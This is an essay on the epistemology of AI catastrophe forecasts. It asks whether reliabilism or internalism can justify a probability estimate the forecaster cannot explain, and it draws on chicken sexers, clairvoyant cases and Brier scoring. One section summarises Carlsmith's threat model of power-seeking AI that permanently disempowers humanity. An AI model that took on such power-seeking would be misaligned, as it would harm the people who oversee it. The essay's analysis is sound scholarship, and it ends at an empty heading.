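# Reliabilist and internalist justification for forecasters who cannot state their grounds

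## Forecasts without stated grounds, and what it is to justify one

A catastrophe estimate is a person's or group's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster by some date. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% for the next ten years but can say only that the number seems right. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has two well-developed accounts of whether that estimate is justified. Reliabilists hold that it can be justified if the process that produced it is dependable, even if the forecaster cannot explain it. Internalists hold that the forecaster must be able to identify reasons for it by reflection. Philosophers have mostly debated this using everyday examples, such as people who sort chicks by sex. AI catastrophe is a harder case for both sides because nobody has observed one and, if it is extinction, nobody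 will be alive to check the forecast.

Some real forecasters resemble the imagined one. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% (Axios 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). In an earlier interview, he gave 10% to 20% and called it a "wild guess" (Nolan 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

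It isn't always clear that such a number is meant as a forecast. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026), Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. Nobody, he said, would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. In 2024 he had said that his own figure was above 50%, and that 10% to 20% took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. So a stated estimate can differ a good deal from the speaker's own confidence. The philosophical question concerns forecasters who do mean their number as a forecast.

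Some forecasters do show their reasoning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the question into six premises, each with a probability that assumes the ones before it: by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that plan and are highly capable (65%); they will have strong incentives to do so (80%); safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40%); some of the unsafe ones will seek power in very damaging ways (65%); this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%); and that will be an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to over 10% a year later. But each of the six probabilities is itself a judgement, and Carlsmith says that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". The breakdown helps because a critic can dispute the probability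 of a single premise and not only the total, but the defence of that probability soon comes down to its seeming right.

### Three conditions behind the same answer

A ground is whatever a belief or estimate rests on, whether or not its holder can describe it. A forecaster who says "It seems right" could be in any of three quite different situations.

A forecaster may have grounds but lack the words for them. Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a line quoted at the head of the essay draft *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020). One of his examples, which *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) also discusses, is that people can pick out a face they know among a million but usually cannot tell how they recognize it, even though they see the whole face. A forecaster in this position can recall the incidents and arguments that cause the worry, but cannot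 explain how they add up to 10% rather than 4%.

Or the forecaster may have grounds that reflection does not reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives an example from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She goes back over the evening and finds nothing to support the conviction. The host is in fact racist, and Nour's belief rests on subtle cues that she picked up without noticing. A researcher with fifteen years in AI might have a sense of danger that works this way.

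The remaining possibility is that the forecaster has no grounds, and said 10 because someone asked for a number and 10 is round and sounds moderate. This explains the estimate but does not support it.

These forecasters all give the same reply and may well feel the same conviction, but philosophers treat them very differently. An internalist can often accept grounds that a forecaster can't put into words, provided they are in the forecaster's mind. Nobody has much of a case that the person who picked a round number is justified. The main disagreement is over people like Nour, and it is awkward that neither she nor anyone else at the table could tell from the strength of her conviction that she wasn't making up her forecast.

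### The chicken sexer and the pottery expert

The literature often uses two examples of people who have a skill but cannot give reasons for their judgments. Chicken sexers sort day-old chicks by sex, and in the usual telling they do so reliably with no idea how. Chicken sexers exist, but philosophers often repeat this story without checking it. The second example is a pottery expert invented by the philosopher Robert Brandom, who can tell Toltec from Aztec sherds by looking but cannot say which features distinguish them. Brandom uses the case to examine how far reliability can substitute for reasons.

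Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, studied professional chick sexers, who are right over 98% of the time at about 1,000 chicks an hour, looking at each for roughly half a second. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered on a set of pictures. He circled the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead that bulges outward in males and is flat or concave in females. They then showed 18 pictures to people with no experience, who got 60.5% right. One group spent about a minute reading a sheet that said where to look and what shape to look for, and scored 84% on a second try. A group that repeated the test without the sheet fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72%.

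This result does not show that a minute's reading beats 24 years of experience, because the pictures came from an older study of rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can press the bead and watch it change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals in a hatchery. The pattern of errors is better evidence of what the novices learned. Before the instructions, the pictures novices found hard correlated only weakly with those professionals found hard (.21). Afterwards the correlation was .82, higher than the .57 between two halves of the professional group. The stated cue seems to have given the novices a good part of whatever the professionals were using.

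The professional chicken sexers could also state some of their grounds. They said they looked for the bead, and some called males "round" and females "pointy". They also said they matched birds to remembered types, and one put the number at 45 for each sex. But sexers do report some verdicts they cannot account for. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) passes on one sexer's remark, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Horsey argues that such verdicts still depend on separate cues that introspection misses, as ordinary reading does. Readers asked whether a word names a flower will often accept "rows", which suggests that they sound out the letters without being aware of it. Chicken sexers therefore probably have some grounds they can state and others they cannot discover by reflection.

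Philosophers' versions also tend to leave out how sexers acquired the skill. Trainees sorted live birds and experts checked the results. When sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each bird correctly sexed and charged 35 cents for each mistake. Archaeologists have laboratory tests that could similarly check judgments about the potsherds. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have had no comparable feedback to learn from.

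### Credence, justification and scores

To believe something is to take it to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The forecaster who sincerely gives a 10% chance of catastrophe has a credence of 0.1 in it, and presumably believes that it won't happen. A belief or credence is justified if its holder is epistemically right to have it, meaning right with respect to getting at the truth.

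A person can have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of the football coach Mike Ditka, who has excellent reasons to expect the Chicago Bears to win the Super Bowl, such as a superior defence, but expects it out of wishful thinking. Philosophers say that Ditka has propositional justification, because good reasons are available to him, but lacks doxastic justification, because his belief is not based on them. A catastrophe forecaster could easily be in the same position, with good arguments available but a probability estimate that reflects a bad week instead.

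Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is in, or reflectively available to, the believer's mind, while externalists hold that it can depend on facts to which the believer has no such access. Two forecasters could be mentally identical, with the same memories, the same arguments and the same feeling that 10% is right, yet have formed their sense of risk differently. Years of work have tuned one forecaster's to real dangers, while the other's formed among people who would have been just as alarmed if there were no danger. Internalists must give both the same verdict, but externalists can say that only one is justified. Most externalists who say so are reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Internalists disagree about what counts as in the mind. Accessibilists count only what reflection can reach, while mentalists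 count mental states as such and so might include some that the believer cannot call to mind, which could help Nour.

"Tends to yield truth" fits beliefs better than credences, since a credence of 0.1 is neither true nor false. Forecasters use two substitutes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given 10% should happen about one time in ten. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one of them happens, calibration is perfect. The nine non-events score 0.1² = 0.01 each and the event scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.09. Someone who said 50% every time would average 0.25. Someone who gave 100% to the right event and 0% to the others would score 0 and would also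 be perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not distinguish a forecaster who can pick out the event from one who only knows how common such events are.

### Who is asking, and why the outcome will not tell them

Arguments about catastrophe estimates tend to conflate whether the forecaster is justified with whether a listener is justified in believing the forecaster, though the answers can differ. The first depends on the process or reasons behind the estimate, and the second depends on what the listener knows about the forecaster. A hatchery owner who has a chick sexer's pay records has excellent reason to trust the sexer's verdicts. A visitor who has never seen the records has much less reason, although the sexer is just as accurate. Most people who hear a catastrophe estimate are in the visitor's position. The mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about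 extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be, not because he was an expert.

Even if a forecaster is justified in giving a number and a listener is justified in believing it, that may not be enough for a government to act on it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby does not have to give anyone a reason, whereas a policymaker who restricts what people may do has to explain why, and can only get the explanation from the forecaster. Applied strictly, this requirement could oblige a government to disregard a reliable forecaster. But the stakes are so large that a rough number may seem enough. Gowers estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points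 would save over eight million lives in expectation.

We can check a chick-sexer's reliability by counting correct calls. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' political forecasts in much the same way. He tied each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is human extinction.

Part of the trouble is that there is only one event, and a credence of 0.1 is compatible with its happening or not happening. There is also no earlier case to estimate from. Astronomers can estimate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing about losing control of a superintelligent system from the nearest comparisons, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Published estimates range from well under 1% to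 far above 10%.

Extinction forecasts are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, another gives 1%, and extinction does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, a hundredfold difference. But survival favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the first gave it a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. If extinction did happen, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, which favours the first forecaster, but no one would be alive to calculate them. So the only results anyone could record favour the lower estimate. A disaster that left survivors could be scored, and it would favour a 10% estimate of its probability over a 1% estimate by ten to one, but this evidence would arrive after the decisions the estimates were supposed to inform.

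## The reliabilist case that a dependable process justifies without reasons

For a reliabilist, a catastrophe estimate may be justified even if nobody will score it in time. Its justification depends on whether the process behind it is dependable, and a process can be dependable before anyone has checked it. Frank Ramsey tied knowledge to reliable processes in 1931, and Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, made reliability the basis of a theory of justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), several epistemologists later saw Goldman's paper as a turning point in their subject.

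### Judging a belief by its causes

Goldman wanted to give conditions for justified belief without using words like "justified", "knows" or "has good grounds", because an account that used them would explain very little. He also refused to assume that people with justified beliefs can say what justifies those beliefs, or even know that the beliefs are justified.

Goldman argued that an account of justification has to mention the causes of a belief, both those that start it and those that keep it going. He reached this view by examining proposals that leave causes out. One counts a belief as justified if its holder is incapable of doubting it, but that would justify the beliefs of religious fanatics and of people too much in awe of the presidency to take in the Watergate evidence against Nixon. Another counts a belief as justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Goldman imagines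 a man called Nelson who comes to believe a complicated mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. Nelson cannot be wrong, because mathematical truths cannot be false, but his belief is not justified. These proposals fail because they don't restrict why the person holds the belief, so a critic can always invent a case in which it has a terrible cause.

Goldman then asked what the good causes of belief have in common. He listed confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, mere hunch or guesswork, and hasty generalization as bad causes, all of which tend to produce errors. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce mostly true beliefs. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning roughly its tendency to produce truths and not falsehoods. This also explains why justification comes in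 degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief about it than someone who glimpsed it far away, and good looks more often produce true beliefs. Goldman declined to say how high the proportion of truths must be, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague on the point. It can be below 100%, so a justified belief can be false.

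By a process Goldman means a general procedure for turning inputs into beliefs, since a single event has no success rate. (Any one belief results from many such procedures, described more or less broadly, which creates the generality problem.) The theory then has two main clauses:

- A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that does not take other beliefs as inputs. Vision is an example.
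- A belief that results from a process working on other beliefs, such as inference, is justified if those other beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths when its inputs are true.

The clause for inference requires only conditional reliability, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions through no fault of the reasoning. Beliefs that meet neither clause are unjustified.

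Goldman concedes in a note that a long series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole. If each of six steps goes right 90% of the time, and a slip at any of them spoils the result, the conclusion is right only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), yet Goldman's clauses seem to count it as justified. He replies that he was trying to capture the everyday idea of justification, which took shape without anyone noticing this problem. The problem matters for arguments about AI catastrophe, which tend to have many steps. Carlsmith avoids it in his six-premise argument by multiplying the premises' probabilities instead of simply accepting each premise.

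### Forgotten evidence and bad hunches

On this theory, justification depends on a belief's history, which the believer may have forgotten. Suppose a researcher studied the arguments about AI risk carefully some years ago, settled on an estimate of about 10%, and has since forgotten everything but the figure. The researcher can no longer defend the estimate. Goldman holds that the belief is still justified if the original evidence was compelling, because memory can preserve a justification after the evidence is forgotten. Forgetting the evidence is probably one of the more common ways people end up with an estimate they can't explain.

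Under reliabilism, not every gut estimate is justified, since Goldman lists hunches and guesses among the faulty processes. If Hinton's number really was a "wild guess," reliabilists have no reason to call it justified. But he also took other people's opinions into account, and pooling informed opinions may be a much more reliable process than guessing.

The word "hunch" can mislead here because it describes how a belief feels to its holder. Nour's conviction about her host would also feel like a hunch to her. Goldman condemns ways of forming beliefs that mostly produce errors, and two forecasters who each report a hunch may have formed their estimates in quite different ways.

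Goldman adds a condition to deal with defeaters. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that time are false. They made this up, and the memories are genuine. Memory is reliable, but Jones seems unjustified in continuing to believe what he remembers. So Goldman requires that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led to giving up the belief. He has in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. A believer who fails to collect new evidence does not violate the condition.

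This could apply to some forecasters. Carlsmith noticed that his central estimate changed with his mood. If a forecaster noticed the same about a gut estimate but kept asserting exactly 10%, the estimate would probably be unjustified even if it came from a dependable source.

### What the theory explains

Reliabilism's main attraction is that it fits ordinary judgements about ordinary beliefs. Most people don't know how sight or memory works and couldn't explain why either can be trusted, but their beliefs about what is in front of them are about as well justified as beliefs get. Goldman makes the same point about animals and young children, who have no views on where their beliefs come from. It would be odd to conclude that none of those beliefs is justified.

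An internalist can reply that someone who sees a dog does have an accessible reason, which is that it looks like a dog. This reply works fairly well for vision, but it is harder to extend to someone who has long forgotten their evidence and has only the conviction left.

Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives two further advantages of reliabilism. It makes clear how justification is connected to truth, and it explains justification by ordinary facts, such as how often a process gets things right. Beddor is only cautiously optimistic, however, and thinks reliabilists need to borrow from rivals who explain justification by evidence.

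Brandom, who invented the pottery expert, accepts what he calls the "Founding Insight" of reliabilism, that people can know things through a dependable capacity without being able to offer reasons. Goldman treats reasoning as just one dependable method among others, valuable in the same way as good eyesight, and lists good reasoning beside perception and memory. Brandom resists extending the insight this way because he thinks that only creatures who give and ask for reasons have beliefs at all.

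If reasoning is one method among others, a forecaster earns credit for writing out an argument only if it makes the estimate more accurate. Stated cues helped novices at chick sexing, but it is much harder to test whether arguments about AI improve catastrophe estimates.

Reliabilists also have an answer to the sceptic. Jane, an ordinary person, believes that she has hands. The sceptic argues that her belief is unjustified because everything would seem the same to her if she were a brain in a vat, receiving signals that imitated normal life. Reliabilists reject this inference. If Jane is not in a vat, her senses connect her dependably with the world, and that is enough to justify her belief without her first proving that she isn't in a vat. This view implies that a brain in a vat with the same experiences and equally careful reasoning would be unjustified through bad luck alone, which many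 internalists find absurd.

A reliabilist can tell the sceptic that beliefs based on sight are justified if sight is reliable, and nearly everyone grants that it is because they already trust their eyes. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can likewise say that their forecasts are justified if the process behind them is reliable, but people disagree about whether it is.

### Nour at the dinner table

Nour, in the "Racist Dinner Table" case from Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020), is much closer to a real forecaster than a brain in a vat is. If pressed, Nour would say that she "just knows" her host is racist. Srinivasan thinks that Nour is intuitively justified. Nour's sensitivity to racism lets her tell dependably who is racist, so she is not right by accident, and she would lose knowledge if someone talked her out of the belief. Nour might be better off if she understood her own ability,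 but Srinivasan denies that she is unjustified without that understanding.

The case also challenges internalists' use of a favourite example, Norman the clairvoyant, whose reliable but unexplained power gives him a true belief about where the President is. Many people judge that Norman is unjustified, but Srinivasan argues that he and Nour are in the same position, since both have a dependable ability they are unaware of and neither can cite any support for the belief. An internalist who relies on the verdict about Norman therefore has to find a relevant difference between the two or explain why it is a mistake to judge that Nour is justified.

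Srinivasan mentions in a note that an externalist could distinguish Nour's method from Norman's because only Nour's has a natural explanation. An experienced AI researcher's sense of danger would resemble Nour's method in this respect, since years of watching systems fail could produce it. But years among worried colleagues could produce the same feeling.

Srinivasan describes a woman, Radha, whose husband beats her and who believes that she deserves it. Her parents, elders and friends all agree, and so does her own careful reflection. Srinivasan thinks that Radha is blameless but not justified, because the people around her have cut her off from the truth. Similarly, a forecaster who absorbed a high estimate from worried colleagues would be unjustified if those colleagues would have been alarmed in any event, however reasonable the estimate seemed from inside the group. So would a forecaster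 who absorbed a low estimate from colleagues with a financial interest in staying calm.

Johnson King (2022), in *Radical internalism*, agrees with Srinivasan that oppressive ideology distorts people's evidence and their ways of forming beliefs, but denies that this favours externalism. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that "justified" has several senses, and that in one of them every true belief may count as justified, or at least every true belief for which there is evidence, whether or not the believer has it. If readers have that sense in mind when they approve of Nour, the case supports reliabilism less than it seems to, because they may be responding to the fact that she is right.

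The example also gives readers information that nobody has about a forecaster, because Srinivasan stipulates that the host is racist and that Nour's sensitivity is dependable. Without those two facts, readers would know only that a guest is sure a friendly host is racist and can't say why, and most would probably want to know more before agreeing that she was justified. This is no objection to Srinivasan, who is asking about Nour's belief and not about what an onlooker should make of it, but everyone judging a forecast of AI catastrophe is in the onlooker's position.

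### A verdict with an "if" in it

According to reliabilism, a 10% estimate that the forecaster cannot explain is justified if a reliable process produced it and the forecaster has no information that ought to lead them to abandon it. This holds even if nobody can tell that the process is reliable. If the process is unreliable, the estimate is unjustified, however sincere the forecaster is and however good the available arguments are. For a credence, reliability would have to mean something like calibration.

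The outcome does not determine whether a forecast was justified. A well-founded estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe remains justified if no catastrophe occurs, as should happen nine times in ten, and a catastrophe would not make a wild guess justified.

It is not obvious how anyone could use the reliabilist standard, and the forecaster can't use it to decide what to believe. In *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, Goldman separates principles that specify what makes a belief justified from principles meant to guide people in choosing beliefs, and says that the two can differ. Ahlstrom-Vij (2019), in *Esoteric Reliabilism*, observes that "form beliefs in a reliable fashion" is no more useful as advice than "believe what's true".

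Reliabilism is a little more useful to someone who has to act on other people's estimates. Suppose an official would put a risk at 1% without the forecaster's estimate, and at 10% if sure that the forecaster's process was reliable. If the official gives a 30% chance that it is reliable, a weighted average comes to 3.7% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%). At a 60% chance the average is 6.4%, and at 3% it is about 1.3%. So an official can make some use of a forecaster who might be reliable before establishing whether they are. But nearly all the difficulty is in choosing between 3% and 60%, and reliabilist theory helps with that only by identifying what to look into. The official needs to know how the forecaster came by the number and how well that way of forming estimates does elsewhere. Being unable to explain an estimate matters only as a clue to the process, and the same is true of fluency.

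Goldman's later work suggests why people disagree so readily about these forecasters. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls approved-list reliabilism, people carry mental lists of processes they think reliable or unreliable, and call a belief justified if its source resembles something on the approved list. An AI researcher's gut estimate resembles both expert judgement, which is on most people's approved list, and a hunch, which is not. Two listeners could therefore apply the same standard and reach opposite verdicts without either checking how accurate such estimates are.

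### Does aiming at reliability make people less reliable?

In a survey of philosophers that Ahlstrom-Vij cites, 42.7% accepted externalism about justification and 26.4% internalism. Ahlstrom-Vij is himself a reliabilist, but thinks it would be bad if many people were. He argues that someone who wants above all to be reliable will treat every ordinary rule for forming beliefs, such as deferring to recognized experts, as a rule of thumb, and drop it whenever another method seems more reliable. People are overconfident about when that is, so someone who keeps overriding a rule that is right 80% of the time will often do worse than someone who simply follows it.

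Much of the evidence comes from comparisons between expert judgement and simple statistical formulas. Ahlstrom-Vij cites a review of nearly 100 social science studies, in which Robyn Dawes and colleagues reported that the formula equalled or beat the expert in virtually every study. Yet people often override such formulas. Psychologists call this the "broken leg problem", after an imaginary formula that predicts how often someone goes to the cinema. It makes sense to ignore the formula on learning that the person has just broken a leg, but people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they really have.

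Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested whether overconfidence leads people to neglect decision aids. In three experiments, participants used five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Ahlstrom-Vij takes the results to show that people neglect such equations because they overrate their own ability to beat them. Overconfidence fell after a laborious remedy in which participants answered questions about their own calibration after the task, studied graphs of how far off they were, and then answered more questions about the graphs.

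He also borrows an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats and pigeons learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Newer work on people who use AI systems partly fits the pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments, found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. But where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, which suggests that overriding a good method can help when the person has the skill to know when to do it.

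One objection to Ahlstrom-Vij is that a sensible reliabilist would read these studies and stick to the rule. He replies that people predictably don't, since they can know a rule is reliable and still feel sure they can improve on it this time. He proposes that only a few well-calibrated people should think in reliabilist terms, and everyone else should learn good rules as if they were basic principles. He therefore calls his reliabilism "esoteric".

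None of this shows that reliabilism is false, and Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't claim it does. He quotes Derek Parfit's point that a theory can be the best one even if people would do better not to believe it. Goldman's distinction supports the same conclusion, because a condition can make beliefs justified without being good to think about while forming them. But the argument weakens the idea that forecasters could become reliable simply by trying. Ahlstrom-Vij also doubts that more effort would help much. He cites research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in which making people accountable for their judgements increased their effort only under special conditions, and more effort sometimes made the judgements worse.

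The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for decision makers, gives a more hopeful view of training. It presents calibration as something people can build through habit, feedback and repetition, and gives weather forecasters and bridge players as examples. Both find out quickly and often whether they were right.

The argument has less force for AI catastrophe than for medical diagnosis, because it depends on there being a good rule to abandon. Nobody has an equation for catastrophe that is right 77% of the time. The nearest substitute is probably a rule of deferring to recognized experts, but they disagree so widely that a forecaster would still have to choose which ones to follow.

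## The internalist case that a forecaster needs reasons within reach

Internalists object that reliabilism makes it a matter of luck whether a careful forecaster's estimate is justified. They care about how well the estimate fits the forecaster's evidence. If a forecaster can say only that 10% seems right, whether that estimate is justified therefore depends partly on how much of the forecaster's mind counts as evidence.

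### Reflection and the rest of the mind

In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) distinguished access internalism, or accessibilism, from mentalism, two views that earlier writers had conflated. They prefer mentalism, which does not require believers to have access to whatever justifies their beliefs. In their version, if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, stored memories included, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent.

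Feldman and Conee argue for mentalism by comparing pairs of people. An expert and a novice bird watcher get the same look at a woodpecker, but only the expert is justified in believing that it is one, because only the expert knows what woodpeckers look like. Bob and Ray both believe that it is hot outside because yesterday's newspaper forecast it. When Bob goes out and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. In each pair, the difference in justification comes with a difference in mental states. Feldman and Conee say this supports internalism but does not prove it.

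Neither view requires believers to state their grounds to others. The bird watcher's knowledge might be that "any bird that looks like that is a woodpecker", which a person can believe without being able to describe the look. Feldman and Conee also reject the requirement that believers know why their evidence justifies their beliefs, since hardly anyone could meet it. So a forecaster doesn't need a theory of how laboratory incidents support a 10% forecast.

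Suppose a forecaster has read hundreds of safety papers and incident reports. Access internalists and mentalists both count the ones she can recall, along with any impressions she can bring to mind but not describe. Others have left traces that affect her estimate but that she could not bring to mind however long she reflected. An access internalist has to leave these traces out, whereas a mentalist can include them. If she estimates 10%, and the material within her reach supports only 3% but everything in her mind together supports 10%, the access internalist will say her estimate is too high and the mentalist can say it is about right.

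Mentalists and access internalists both have trouble saying which mental states can justify a belief. Beddor points out that most philosophers who explain justification by evidence would not count as evidence a repressed memory that would take years of therapy to recover. A mentalist who excludes that memory needs a reason to include the forecaster's lost incident reports. Access is also hard to define. Someone who glimpses a speckled hen has an experience of many speckles but may not know how many. And if having access to a mental state means being in a position to believe justifiably that one is in it, the access internalist's account of justification is circular.

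Both are also theories of propositional justification only because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can't generally discover by reflection what caused their beliefs. A forecaster who looks for reasons may therefore find good ones and still not know whether they produced the forecast.

### The feeling that a number is right

A forecaster's feeling that a number is right might itself be a reason. Alvin Plantinga, a critic of internalism, observed that 2+1=3 has a "felt attractiveness" and 2+1=5 feels absurd. He argued that if internalists count such feelings as evidence, they will have to call every belief justified, because whatever people believe seems true to them. Feldman and Conee reply that some beliefs come reluctantly or out of fear and have no such attraction, and that having a little evidence for a belief doesn't mean having strong evidence on balance.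 An internalist can therefore give some weight to a forecaster's sense that 10% is right and still find that other evidence outweighs it.

The same goes for the researcher who once studied the arguments and now remembers only the figure. Goldman's example is Sally, who read in the New York Times that broccoli is healthy and has forgotten where she learned it. Feldman and Conee suggest that she is still justified because the memory is vivid and confident, or because she knows that her memory is generally accurate and has picked up other information about vegetables. Goldman then changes Sally's source to the National Enquirer and concludes that her belief is unjustified. Feldman and Conee disagree, because Sally has lost the reason she once had to distrust the belief and reasonably thinks that she usually relies on good sources. If she had learned about peas from the Times and broccoli from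 the Enquirer, and had forgotten both sources, it would be unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other.

On this view, two researchers who both estimate 10%, one from a careful study and the other from a sensational video, could now be equally justified if both have forgotten where the number came from. That seems right about what each should now think. But an official who had to use one of their estimates would badly want to know which came from the study.

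### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known argument against reliabilism uses people who have a reliable power and no reason to trust it. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes the clairvoyants Laurence BonJour presented before his main example, Norman. Samantha believes that the President is in New York despite good evidence that he is elsewhere. Casper has tested his power many times and never confirmed it. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. All three have a reliable power and are right about the President. An externalist could accept that they are unjustified by also requiring that a believer have no good reason to doubt the belief or the way it arose. Norman meets that condition because he has no evidence about the President's whereabouts, and none for or against clairvoyance or his having it.

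BonJour argues that Norman is "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" in holding his belief about where the President is, whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he believes he is clairvoyant and relies on that, his belief about the President rests on an irrational one, because he has no reason to think that he is clairvoyant or even that clairvoyance is possible. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he could not have found out where the President is, so he ought to treat the belief as an unfounded hunch and drop it.

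BonJour adds that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, BonJour says, it would be rational to choose the one about the Attorney General. An onlooker who knew about Norman's power could read the President's location off him as if he were a thermometer, but Norman is in no position to do this.

In Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's brain that measures the air temperature and causes matching thoughts. Truetemp comes to believe that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and never checks. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this. Mattey (2002) explains in *Externalism and the Truth Connection* that Lehrer is interested in knowing that one's information is correct, which involves assessing its source, and Truetemp has not assessed his. Mattey thinks that externalists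 are mostly describing a simpler kind of knowledge, which animals and small children also have, and that arguing over which kind deserves the name is sterile.

Beddor uses the Truetemp case to test theories of justification and points to the precision of Truetemp's beliefs. Ordinary people can't tell the temperature to half a degree, and Truetemp has no reason to think he is unusual. A forecaster who insists on 10% rather than 5% or 20% raises a similar doubt.

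Reliabilists have tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions on an ability's origin. Jack Lyons requires non-inferential beliefs to come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, which rules out an implant. A researcher's sense of danger might well pass this test if years of work had trained it. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines Noramoon, whose species evolved clairvoyance. She was born without it, but an hour after birth, exposure to radioactive waste gave her a better version than theirs. Beddor thinks she is as justified as the rest of her species.

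### Responsibility

BonJour thinks Norman has failed in a duty that people have to reflect critically on their beliefs. Someone who does this, he says, will not believe things that, as far as they know, they have no reliable way of finding out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out a more general argument from responsibility to internalism. If two people are alike internally and form the same beliefs in the same way, then one is blameless only if the other is. Someone who is blameless has not failed in any duty about what to believe, and a belief that a person can hold without failing in such a duty is justified. So people who are alike internally are justified in believing the same things.

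The usual externalist reply, which Srinivasan makes about Radha, is that a blameless person may still lack justification. Beddor illustrates this with a driver doing 61 in a 60 zone whose speedometer has just broken and shows 59. The driver has broken the speed limit, but nobody should blame them for it. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who took her 10% from a literature with a bias she couldn't detect would have an excuse but no justification.

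Internalists tend to find that distinction artificial when applied to beliefs. Stewart Cohen wrote that "reasonable" and "rational" are virtually synonyms for "justified", and that if reliabilists want to use "justified" for something else, epistemologists were interested in reasonableness all along. The dispute is clearly partly about the word, but it also matters in practice, because a reasonable estimate from a biased literature is still a bad guide to how much danger there is.

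Other critics deny that there is any such duty. Robert Fogelin observed that people can tell without looking that their legs are slightly parted, although most have never heard of proprioception, let alone reflected on its reliability. They don't seem irresponsible for believing it. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also argues that BonJour's case depends on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Fogelin's example helps a catastrophe forecaster less than it helps Norman's defenders generally, because people who often misjudged the position of their legs would soon discover their mistakes, while a catastrophe forecaster may not.

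An externalist can also say that beliefs like these are involuntary, so responsibility doesn't apply to them. BonJour answers that a person who can't help having a belief can still set it aside when reasoning and acting. A forecaster who can't help feeling that the risk is 10% can likewise decline to publish the number or plan around it.

### The deceived believer

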